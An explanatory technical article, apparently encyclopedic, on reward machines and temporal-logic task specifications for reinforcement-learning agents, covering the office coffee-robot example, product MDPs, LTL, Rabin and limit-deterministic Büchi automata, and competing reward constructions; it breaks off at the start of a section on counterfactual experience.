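# Reward machines and automata-based task specifications for learning agents

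## How a task is given to a learning agent

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task and outputs the agent's reward accordingly. Reward machines are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Usually a programmer sets the task by writing a reward function, and the agent receives only the function's numerical output. Reward machines and related methods replace this function with an explicit description of the task, either an automaton or a formula of temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events). Anyone can then check a run of the agent against the description to see whether the run succeeded, failed or is still unfinished.

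The usual example is an office robot. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) places an agent on a grid representing an office floor. The floor has a coffee machine, a mail pick-up point, an office, four marked spots (A, B, C and D) and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking any decorations.

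### States, actions and reward

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the grid that is 12 cells by 9. The state is the robot's position, and the four actions are up, down, left and right. Each action moves the robot in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks it.

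A first attempt at a reward function might pay 1 for the step into the office, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives on the second step and 0.729 on the fourth.

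A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. To find a good one, many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value $q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, the simplest of these algorithms, estimates the Q-values of the best policy, and corrects one estimate after every step:

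$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this difference that the update adds to the old estimate.

Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the office is at cell (4,4). The first time the robot steps down into the office from (4,5), the estimate for that step rises to 0.5. On the next run, the step from (4,6) down to (4,5) earns no reward, but its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because the step after it now has a positive estimate. Value spreads backwards from the office in this way. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random so that it keeps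 exploring.

### Why the robot's position is not enough

In Parac and colleagues' example, a robot starts at (4,6) in a grid, beside a coffee machine at (3,6). If it goes straight to the office (down, down), its return is 0.9. If it gets coffee on the way (left, right, down, down), its return is 0.729. So under "reward 1 at the office" the best policy skips the coffee, because the detour adds no reward and delays the one at the office, which discounting then reduces.

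To fix this, the reward function would have to give a reward only when the robot has coffee. It cannot, because its only inputs are the robot's position before and after the step and the action between them. Both routes end with the same step, from (4,5) down to (4,4), which should earn 1 on the coffee route and 0 on the direct one. No function of position and action can return both values. The task needs a history-dependent (also called "non-Markovian") reward, which depends on what happened earlier.

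If Q-learning over positions uses such a reward, runs with coffee raise the estimate for the last step and runs without it lower the estimate, so the result mostly reflects how the robot happened to explore. A policy that assigns one action to each position also cannot follow the coffee route, because the robot stands at (4,6) twice and must go left the first time and down the second.

For this one task, a programmer could add a "carrying coffee" flag to the state, but other tasks need other memory. In the lecture *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, McIlraith (2021) shows a reward function for the task "visit A, B, C and D, in order" that keeps a counter in a global variable. The code works, but the agent has no access to the counter because it is inside the reward function. An automaton provides a uniform way to write down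 such memory where the agent can use it.

### Propositions, traces and automata

The description starts from propositions, which are named yes-or-no facts about the environment at one moment. The coffee task needs three: *coffee* (the robot is at the coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *decoration* (it has stepped on a decoration). In this set-up, *coffee* is true only at the moment of pick-up and is false one step later, although the robot still has the cup.

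A labelling function detects which propositions are true after each step. It returns {coffee} for the step left from (4,6) to (3,6) and the empty set for most other steps. The sequence of these sets over a run is the run's trace. The coffee route has the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, where the first {} describes the starting cell. The direct route has the trace {}, {}, {office}. The two runs end with the same step, but their traces differ.

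A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, an alphabet of input symbols, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) also uses this standard definition. The automaton reads a trace one symbol at a time and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Here each symbol is a set of propositions, so three propositions give eight possible symbols.

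The automaton for the coffee task has four states. Call them $u_0$ (no coffee yet), $u_1$ (coffee in hand), *done* and *failed*.

- In $u_0$, a set that contains *decoration* leads to *failed*. A set that contains *coffee* and no *decoration* leads to $u_1$. Anything else, *office* included, leaves the automaton in $u_0$.
- In $u_1$, *decoration* again leads to *failed*, *office* without *decoration* leads to *done*, and anything else changes nothing.
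- *Done* and *failed* have no exits, and *done* is the only accepting state.

A reward machine is essentially this automaton with a reward on each transition, which is 1 for the move from $u_1$ to *done* and 0 for every other move.

The table shows the coffee route and a second run in which the robot goes to the office without coffee and then walks into a decoration.

| Step | Coffee route | Machine state afterwards | Clumsy run | Machine state afterwards |
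|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {} | $u_0$ | {} | $u_0$ |
| 1 | {coffee} | $u_1$ | {} | $u_0$ |
| 2 | {} | $u_1$ | {office} | $u_0$ |
| 3 | {} | $u_1$ | {} | $u_0$ |
| 4 | {office} | *done* | {decoration} | *failed* |

Parac and colleagues use "goal trace" for a trace like the coffee route's and "dead-end trace" for one like the clumsy run's. If the clumsy run had stopped after step 3, its trace would be incomplete, because the robot would have received no reward but could still turn back for the coffee.

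### Putting position and machine state together

The machine state (the automaton's current state) records the piece of history that the position lacks, so the agent's state should be the pair of position and machine state. The enlarged decision problem is the product of the environment and the automaton. The robot moves with the same probabilities as before, and the transition function updates the machine state after each step.

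In the product, the step from (4,5) down to (4,4) becomes two different steps, one from ((4,5), $u_1$) with reward 1 and one from ((4,5), $u_0$) with reward 0. The reward again depends only on the current step, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original problem with its reward machine. The only change Q-learning needs is to replace $s$ with $(s,u)$ in the update rule. The product also resolves the conflict at (4,6), because the best action there is to move left when the machine state is $u_0$ and down when it is $u_1$.

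This enlarges the state space from the 108 positions of the 12-by-9 grid to 432 pairs, although the task is already over in half of those. The number of pairs grows in proportion to the size of the automaton. The agent also has to track the machine state while it acts, so the labelling function must run for as long as the policy is in use.

### Achievement, safety and reach-avoid

"Deliver coffee to the office" is an achievement condition, which requires something to become true at some time. "Break no decoration" is a safety condition, which requires that something never happen or that something hold throughout. A partial run can show that an achievement condition has been met, but not that it has failed, because a robot that has not delivered the coffee may still do so. A partial run can also show that a safety condition has been violated, for example when a vase breaks, but not that it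 has been satisfied, because a vase may still break later in the run.

Most useful tasks require an agent both to stay safe and to reach a goal. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can typically stay safe by never moving, and can, at least in theory, reach its goal more easily by ignoring the safety constraints. A reach-avoid task combines the two requirements by asking the agent to reach a target set of states without first entering a forbidden set. When outcomes are partly random, the natural measure of success is the highest probability with which the system can reach the target within a given time without first entering the forbidden set, as in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026).

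Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why solving the two halves separately and combining the answers can fail, and the office example illustrates both. First, if a vase fills the only doorway to the office, the robot can reach the office or keep the vase whole, but not both. Second, a robot sliding across a wet floor towards a vase cannot stay safe forever, but it still completes the reach-avoid task if it passes through the office first.

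The coffee task is a reach-avoid task in the product. Its target set is every pair whose machine state is *done*, and its forbidden set is every pair whose machine state is *failed*.

### The same task as a formula

Drawing an automaton is one way to write a task down. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is another. It adds four operators to ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
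- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- φ U ψ: ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that ("until").

The achievement condition "deliver at some time" is written F *a*, and the safety condition "never break" is G ¬*b*. One of McIlraith's household examples, "do not vacuum while someone is sleeping", becomes G ¬(vacuum ∧ sleeping). A simple reach-avoid task is ¬*b* U *a*.

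The exact definitions matter more than the English readings. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the operators for runs that end. In their semantics φ U ψ is true at position $i$ of a trace if ψ is true at some position $j \ge i$ and φ is true at every position from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$. So φ may be false at the very moment ψ comes true. The coffee task has to allow for that:

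¬decoration U (coffee ∧ ¬decoration ∧ X (¬decoration U (office ∧ ¬decoration)))

The formula means that no decoration breaks before or during the pick-up, and that from the next step on, none breaks before or during the delivery. The extra copies of "¬decoration" cover the pick-up and delivery steps, because "until" constrains only the steps before them. The X makes the delivery come strictly after the pick-up. Without it, the agent would complete the task in one step at a cell that was both coffee machine and office.

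Any LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The four-state automaton above is the smallest one for this formula. (Infinite traces need automata with a different acceptance rule.) A person can therefore write either the formula or the automaton, whichever is easier, and the agent learns in the same kind of product either way.

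### What can still go wrong

A precise specification leaves three questions open, and a good answer to one of them does not help with the others.

Does the formula match what the person meant? Here is another candidate for the coffee task:

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ X F office)

The shorter formula agrees with the longer one on every run that stops at the delivery. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way back, the run still satisfies the longer formula but violates the shorter one. Someone who says "break no decoration" probably wants the vase to survive the return trip too, though this can't be confirmed from the logic. Writing F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬decoration is a worse mistake, because a robot can satisfy it by visiting the office before the coffee machine.

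A task specification relies on the labelling function to detect events correctly. On a grid, the function only has to look up a cell. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse robot, for which reaching the right box might mean being within a certain distance of a box whose ID is H123 and whose weight is below 10. Programmers typically write such checks by hand for each task, which the paper describes as error-prone. Parac and colleagues add that sensors and AI models rarely detect events perfectly. If the coffee detector fires at an empty machine, the automaton moves to $u_1$ and the robot collects its reward for delivering nothing, even though the formula is correct.

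*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) takes the goal to be the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, that is, the highest chance of producing a run that satisfies the formula. Maximising a discounted reward of 1 for success approximates this goal but can favour a different policy. Suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot can choose between a four-step route with a 10% chance of breaking a vase and an eight-step route with no risk. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.66 and the safe one about 0.48, so the agent takes the risky route. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are about 0.87 and 0.93, and it takes the safe one. The reward machine for the coffee task also gives 0 for both a broken vase and an unfinished task, so a robot that has no way of delivering the coffee loses no reward by breaking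 every decoration on the floor.

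## From temporal logic to reward, 1996–2020

Planning researchers attached rewards to temporal formulas two decades before reward machines appeared. In planning, unlike in reinforcement learning, a good policy is computed from transition probabilities that are known in advance. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) lets the designer state a history-dependent reward by assigning values to formulas about the past. Its algorithm then constructs an equivalent, larger MDP with an ordinary reward, which any standard method can solve.

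### Formulas about the past

Past-time LTL has operators that look backwards:

- Y φ: φ was true at the previous step.
- φ S ψ: ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every step since ("since").
- O φ: φ is true now or was true at some earlier step ("once").

A reward function is a list of pairs, each with a formula and an amount. At every step the agent receives the amounts whose formulas are true of the run so far. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), list some useful cases. The formula g ∧ ¬Y O g pays only the first time the agent reaches g, while O g pays at g and at every step afterwards. Other formulas pay for answering a request within k steps. For the coffee task, a designer could pay 1 for the formula below and end the run there:

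office ∧ Y O coffee ∧ ¬O decoration

The translation into a larger MDP relies on one equivalence:

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y (φ S ψ))

Whether "φ since ψ" is true now depends only on the present step and on whether it was true one step ago. The enlarged state therefore only has to store one bit per temporal subformula instead of the whole history. The coffee formula needs two bits, "coffee so far" and "decoration so far". When both are false, the corresponding machine state is $u_0$. When only "coffee so far" is true, it is $u_1$, and whenever "decoration so far" is true, it is *failed*.

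Keeping two versions of *failed* is wasteful, increasingly so on longer formulas. The simpler of two translations by Bacchus and colleagues keeps every such distinction. The other first works out which subformulas can still affect the reward and drops the rest, but that analysis can take exponential space. No translation can avoid all of the growth, because rewarding "φ was true exactly k steps ago" requires the state to record the last k truth values of φ, which have $2^k$ combinations. Past-time formulas also cannot express some simple patterns that a small automaton can, such as "p has been true at every step and the number of steps is even".

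Thiébaux and colleagues developed a forward-looking alternative with a special symbol, $\$$, that means "reward now". The formula ¬g U (g ∧ $\$$) gives a reward the first time g is true (U is a weak "until", which does not require g ever to happen). After each step, the planner rewrites the formula into what remains to be checked. It builds only the part of the larger MDP that its search reaches, which matters when the full MDP is too big to enumerate.

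### Endless tasks and Rabin automata

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to agents that do not know the transition probabilities, and to tasks that never end. Two patterns are common in such tasks. G F green means that green is true infinitely often, as on a patrol. F G green means that from some moment on green is always true, as when a controller stabilises a system. For tasks that do end, a formula over finite traces compiles into a reward machine that gives a reward on success. These two formulas have no moment of success to reward, because no finite run can settle whether they hold.

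The method uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, which exists for every LTL formula. Its acceptance rule is a list of pairs, each with a set of good states and a set of bad states. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues form the product of the automaton and the environment, pick one pair, and give positive reward in its good states, negative reward in its bad states and 0 elsewhere. They repeat this for each pair and check which resulting policy satisfies the formula. Their theorem states that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, the learner will find such a policy when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

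They tried the method on two simulations. In a 5-by-5 grid, the agent had to keep visiting A and B forever and never enter C, though its moves often slipped. The product had 150 states, the rewards were 500 and −500, and γ was 0.98. After 600 trials of 200 random steps each, the learner had a policy that satisfied the specification. The second simulation was a traffic network with two junctions and 11,840 product states. The formula required two queues to stay at or below 30 vehicles from some point on, two others to drop to 10 or fewer again and again, and one signal to stay green for at least three time steps whenever it turned green. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model violated the formula, but after further learning on the true dynamics, it often satisfied the formula.

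### Operators that expire

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that a reward function tuned for one environment can fail in another. In their example, an agent must reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p, but otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. The first action never succeeds at the task, so the second is the right choice for every p below 1.

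Suppose γ is 0.8, the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action better. At p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the trap's total discounted penalty is r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r, and 0.3 × 5r is more than the penalty of r for a single bad step. The formula ¬bad U goal ranks the two actions correctly at both values of p. The reward function again fails because it has no memory, since one that penalizes only the first bad state also works at both values.

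LTL has a weakness of its own. Take G green, and compare an action that keeps green true with probability exactly 1 at each step with an action that does so with probability 0.999999. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, and no fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart. (Yang and colleagues later proved that the difficulty is general.)

Geometric LTL (GLTL) softens the operators. At each step, every temporal operator has a small probability μ of expiring. The formula $\mathrm{G}_\mu$ green is satisfied if green stays true until the operator expires, and $\mathrm{F}_\mu$ green if green comes true before then. If green fails with probability ε at each step, the chance of satisfying $\mathrm{G}_\mu$ green is

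$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + (1-\mu)\,\varepsilon}$$

At μ = 0.1 this equals 1 for ε = 0 and 0.991 for ε = 0.001, so a small error in the agent's estimates causes only a small error in the value. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) that GLTL objectives are learnable from a finite number of samples.

Littman and colleagues compile each formula into a small MDP whose random transitions represent expiry, and combine it with the environment. In one test, the agent had to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then go to a green cell. Combining the formula's MDP with the 25-state grid produced a 98-state problem. The agent walked around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ended once the agent reached red.

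The drawback is that the agent now maximises the probability of a different formula and tends to hurry to finish before the operators expire. As μ approaches 0, the value of $\mathrm{G}_\mu$ green approaches that of G green, but nested operators may not converge this way. For example, a run in which green is true at every second step satisfies G F green, but if both operators in $\mathrm{G}_\mu \mathrm{F}_\mu$ green expire at the same rate, its GLTL value under the paper's construction tends to 2/3 as μ shrinks. The value gets close to 1 only if the inner operator expires far more rarely than the outer one.

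### Where the Rabin reward fails

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave two counterexamples to the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues. The first has four cells in a square, and the agent can rest or go. From the starting cell, "go" leads to the neighbour in the same row with probability p and to the neighbour in the same column with probability 1 − p. The diagonal cell is off limits. The task is to settle permanently in either neighbour:

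(F G $g_0$ ∨ F G $g_1$) ∧ G ¬b

This is easy. The agent goes once, rests wherever it lands, and succeeds with probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has two pairs, one for each neighbour. With p = 0.5 and the reward for the row neighbour, an agent that lands in the column neighbour earns nothing by resting there, so it moves again. Half the time it returns to the start, and half the time it enters the diagonal cell. Its probability of success P satisfies P = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × P, which gives P = 2/3. The other pair also gives 2/3. A larger penalty or a γ closer to 1 does not raise this probability.

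The error is in a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues state without proof. In effect, they claim that if a policy succeeds with probability 1, a single pair accepts every loop in which the agent might end up. Here the good policy ends in one of two loops, and a different pair accepts each. The agent finds out which pair it needs only after the first move, but the designer has to choose the pair for the reward beforehand.

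The second counterexample needs only one pair, with no bad states. The task is to keep returning to green forever and never enter a blue cell. One action guarantees this, while another can fail but yields more visits to green on average. When the risky action is more likely to succeed than fail, the policy with the highest average reward takes it. Rewards add up over visits, whereas the formula requires only that the visits never stop. Hahn and colleagues prefer a policy that is certain to accept every ten steps to one that accepts at every step but has a 50% chance of never accepting. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so maximizing average reward favors the second policy.

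### Choosing when to commit

A Büchi automaton has a simpler acceptance rule, which avoids the choice between pairs. It has one set of accepting transitions, and it accepts a trace if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. However, no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G green. If one did, it would eventually take an accepting transition when given green at every step, because green forever satisfies the formula. The trace could then have one step without green, followed by green until the next accepting transition. Repeating this forever produces a trace that the automaton accepts, although green fails infinitely often, which violates the formula.

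A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) avoids this by allowing a small amount of free choice. Its states are split into two parts. The second part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and has no way back to the first. In the version that most reinforcement learning work uses, the only free choices are jumps from the first part to the second that read no input. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio describe such a jump as a single "guess" in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020).

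The LDBA for F G green needs three states:

- *Waiting* stays put whatever happens, and never accepts. A free jump leads from it to *committed*.
- *Committed* takes an accepting transition back to itself at each step where green is true. The first step without green leads to *dead*.
- *Dead* has no exit.

In the product, the jump becomes an extra action, "commit", which changes the machine state but not the environment. The agent has to choose when to commit because the trace so far doesn't show whether green will last. The run fails if any step after the commit lacks green, and it is not accepted if the agent never commits. Once the agent has learned its environment, it can wait to commit until it reaches a place where it can keep green true. In the four-cell example, it moves first, sees where it has landed, and then commits to that neighbour.

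This does not work for every automaton with free choices, since in some of them the right choice depends on random events that have not happened yet. Hahn and colleagues use a translation that avoids such automata. With this translation, a policy's chance of acceptance in the product never exceeds its chance of satisfying the formula, and some policy that depends only on the current product state achieves the highest possible chance of satisfying it.

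### From endless acceptance to reaching one state

The agent still needs a reward for taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues add a sink to the product, a state that the agent can never leave. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, the run moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues as before. The agent's goal is to maximise the probability of reaching the sink, a problem for which standard algorithms exist.

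A run that takes k accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability $1 - \zeta^k$. With ζ = 0.99, a policy that takes ten accepting transitions and then fails scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. A policy that keeps taking accepting transitions forever scores 1, whether it takes one every step or every thousandth step.

The score is never below the true satisfaction probability, but it can be above it, because runs that eventually fail collect some credit on the way. Let $a$ be a policy's true satisfaction probability, and $f$ the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final loop. Hahn and colleagues show that the score $p(\zeta)$ satisfies

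$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\, f$$

Suppose policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and its failed runs never accept. Policy B satisfies it with probability 0.85, and its failed runs accept 100 times before failing. At ζ = 0.99, B scores 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.634 ≈ 0.945, so the agent wrongly prefers it to A, which scores 0.9. At ζ = 0.999, B scores about 0.864, so the agent correctly prefers A.

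It is enough to consider the finitely many policies that depend only on the product state, so there is a gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Any ζ for which (1 − ζ) times the largest $f$ is below δ gives the right answer. The scheme is thus correct for all ζ above some threshold, not only in the limit. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 is correct in theory, because only policies that never fail score 1.

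Hahn and colleagues implemented the construction in a tool called Mungojerrie and ran it on 21 models with between 3 and 122 environment states. The models included their own two counterexamples and versions of the grid and traffic problems from Sadigh and colleagues. For each model, a standard learning algorithm estimated the highest satisfaction probability without access to the transition probabilities, and a model checker (a program that computes such probabilities exactly from the full model) confirmed the answer. The highest probability was 1 in 19 models, including both counterexamples, and 0.823 and 0.5 in the other two. This is good evidence that the construction works on small problems, but only two models test the case where the theory requires ζ to exceed a threshold.

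A further experiment shows that ζ matters even when the theory allows any value. The model has 41 states and one real decision. Action a leads down a chain that accepts at every step but ends in a loop that never accepts. Action b leads down a chain with no accepting transitions and then to a loop that accepts forever. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five runs. At low ζ, the agent almost always reached the sink while still in action a's chain, so Q-learning gave the two actions equal values. The policy mixed them and satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ rose, the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for action a fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

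A higher ζ also makes the agent's only reward rarer, because a run has to accept 1/(1 − ζ) times on average before it reaches the sink. That is 100 times at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 times at ζ = 0.9999.

### Other rewards on the same automaton

Hasanbeig and colleagues, in work going back to *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018), keep the LDBA but reward the agent along the way. Some formulas give several accepting sets, each of which the run must visit infinitely often. G F A ∧ G F B, for example, gives one set for A and one for B. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2019) defines an "accepting frontier", the list of sets the agent has still to visit in the current round. Visiting a set on the list earns a reward and removes it from the list. When the agent has visited them all, the list starts again. An agent that has just visited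 A therefore earns nothing more there until it has visited B. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) explains that the agent can track the automaton by reading labels as it goes, without building the whole product in advance.

Oura and colleagues object that the agent cannot observe the frontier. For G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c they draw an automaton with a single live state, so the machine state is the same whether a or b is due next. The reward then depends on history missing from the agent's state, which is the problem the product was supposed to solve. This automaton contradicts a proposition in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state. Oura and colleagues fix the problem by adding one bit per accepting set to the machine state. They show that their method learns an optimal policy when γ is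 close enough to 1. However, they say a policy "satisfies" a formula if its satisfaction probability is above zero, which is much weaker than requiring the highest possible probability.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of $1 - \gamma_B$, and later rewards are discounted by $\gamma_B$. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. Ten acceptances in a row followed by none are worth $1 - \gamma_B^{10}$, the same as in the sink construction with $\zeta = \gamma_B$, but here the agent receives a small certain reward at each acceptance instead of a small chance of ending the run in success.

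The table compares these schemes with a plain reward of 0.01 per acceptance and a single discount factor of 0.99.

| Behaviour | True probability | One discount factor, 0.99 | Hahn and colleagues, ζ = 0.99 | Bozkurt and colleagues, $\gamma_B$ = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts at every tenth step | 1 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.991 |
| Accepts ten times in a row, then never | 0 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
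| Accepts at every step or never, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A single discount factor ranks the coin toss in the last row above the reliable policy that accepts every ten steps, and using two factors corrects the order. The scores of Bozkurt and colleagues approach the true probabilities as both factors approach 1, provided that 1 − γ shrinks faster than $1 - \gamma_B$. If γ is exactly 1, the equation for the value in a loop with no accepting state reduces to V = V, which any number solves. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*.

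Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) reviewed these methods in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*. To their knowledge, only the schemes of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues guaranteed an optimal policy for full LTL over infinite runs. They classed the frontier rewards as having only empirical support. Their own method keeps the LDBA, adds a counter of accepting visits to the product, and uses a state-dependent discount factor, as Bozkurt and colleagues do.

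The LDBA is still in use, but the reward built on it varies. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) uses an LDBA for (F G a) ∨ F (b ∧ F c), in which the agent can either commit to keeping a true or reach b and then c. The guarantees are harder to use in practice. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticizes earlier methods with guarantees for needing too many samples and leaving it unclear how to set their key parameters. For example, the threshold for ζ depends on δ and on the largest $f$, and the agent cannot calculate either without the transition probabilities, which it is meant to learn without.

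## Reward machines and the algorithms that use them, 2018–2022

When a task has an end, a simple choice of reward is 1 when the agent's automaton reaches the accepting state and 0 before then. Learning from that reward can be slow, because an agent that explores at random may take a long time to deliver its first coffee. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed reward machines as a remedy in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an agent in an unfamiliar environment cannot know the transition probabilities in advance, but that a programmer wrote the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its code from the agent. With access to the code, an agent can use the fact that coffee delivery has two stages and start learning the second before it has completed the first.

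### The definition

The standard definition comes from *Reward Machines*, the longer paper with the office example, which appeared in a journal in 2022. There Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine, for a set of propositions $P$, environment states $S$ and actions $A$, as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the start state.
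- $F$ is a set of terminal states, in which the task is over. It is empty for tasks that never end.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U \cup F$ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions, and gives the next machine state.
- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ gives each machine state an entire reward function of the ordinary kind, $r(s,a,s')$.

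If the machine is in state $u$ and the agent's action $a$ takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$. The machine then moves to state $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the labelling function's output for the step.

A simple reward machine outputs numbers instead of reward functions, so its $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ depends only on the machine state and the true propositions. The coffee machine is a simple reward machine. The general form is useful when the reward depends on details the propositions leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. The general form also covers every simple machine, because the reward function attached to a state can call the labelling function.

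A reward machine with one state is an ordinary reward function. More states let the reward depend on history, but only through what a finite memory can record, so a reward that depends on an unbounded count requires adding a counter or a stack.

### Compiling other languages into reward machines

In 2019, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in *LTL and Beyond* that people who don't want to design a state machine by hand write reward functions in whichever formal language suits them and translate the result into a reward machine. A learning algorithm for reward machines then works for all of these languages.

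The translation takes a list of formulas, each with a reward amount, as in *Rewarding Behaviors*. It converts each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, then combines the automata into one machine whose state is the tuple of their states. On each step, the machine outputs the sum of the amounts for the automata that are in an accepting state after that step.

For example, a designer might assign a reward of 5 to coffee and 2 to mail. If each formula gives a four-state automaton, the combined machine has at most 16 states and four possible rewards (0, 2, 5 and 7). In general, its size is at most the product of the sizes of the automata. For the temporal logics, the size of each automaton is doubly exponential in the length of its formula in the worst case, but Camacho and colleagues say that existing translation tools work well in practice.

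Because the agent is paid whenever the trace so far satisfies a formula, a natural formula can pay too often. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, "eventually coffee, and then eventually the office" stays true, so the agent would collect the reward again on every later step. Camacho and colleagues prevent this with a third condition:

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G (coffee → G (office ↔ last))

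Here "last" is true only at the final step of the trace. The trace so far always ends at the present step, so the third condition requires the robot to be at the office now for the first time since it got the coffee. The whole formula is therefore true once, at delivery. A terminal state has the same effect, and the 2022 definition includes terminal states for tasks like this.

The method accepts LTL over finite traces, past-time LTL, regular expressions and linear dynamic logic (an extension of LTL that can express everything a finite automaton can). It also accepts parts of Golog, a language for programming agents, and of TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. From LTL over infinite traces, it accepts only safe formulas, whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps, and co-safe formulas, whose satisfaction can always be detected after finitely many steps.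 G F green and F G green are neither safe nor co-safe, so they still need an automaton for infinite traces, such as an LDBA.

### Counterfactual experience

The baseline for all the algorithms is Q-learning on the product, which updates one estimate per step, for the agent's current machine state. This method uses the machine only as memory. What the agent learns about walking to the office without coffee stays in the estimates for $u_0$, so it has to learn the same walk again for $u_1$.

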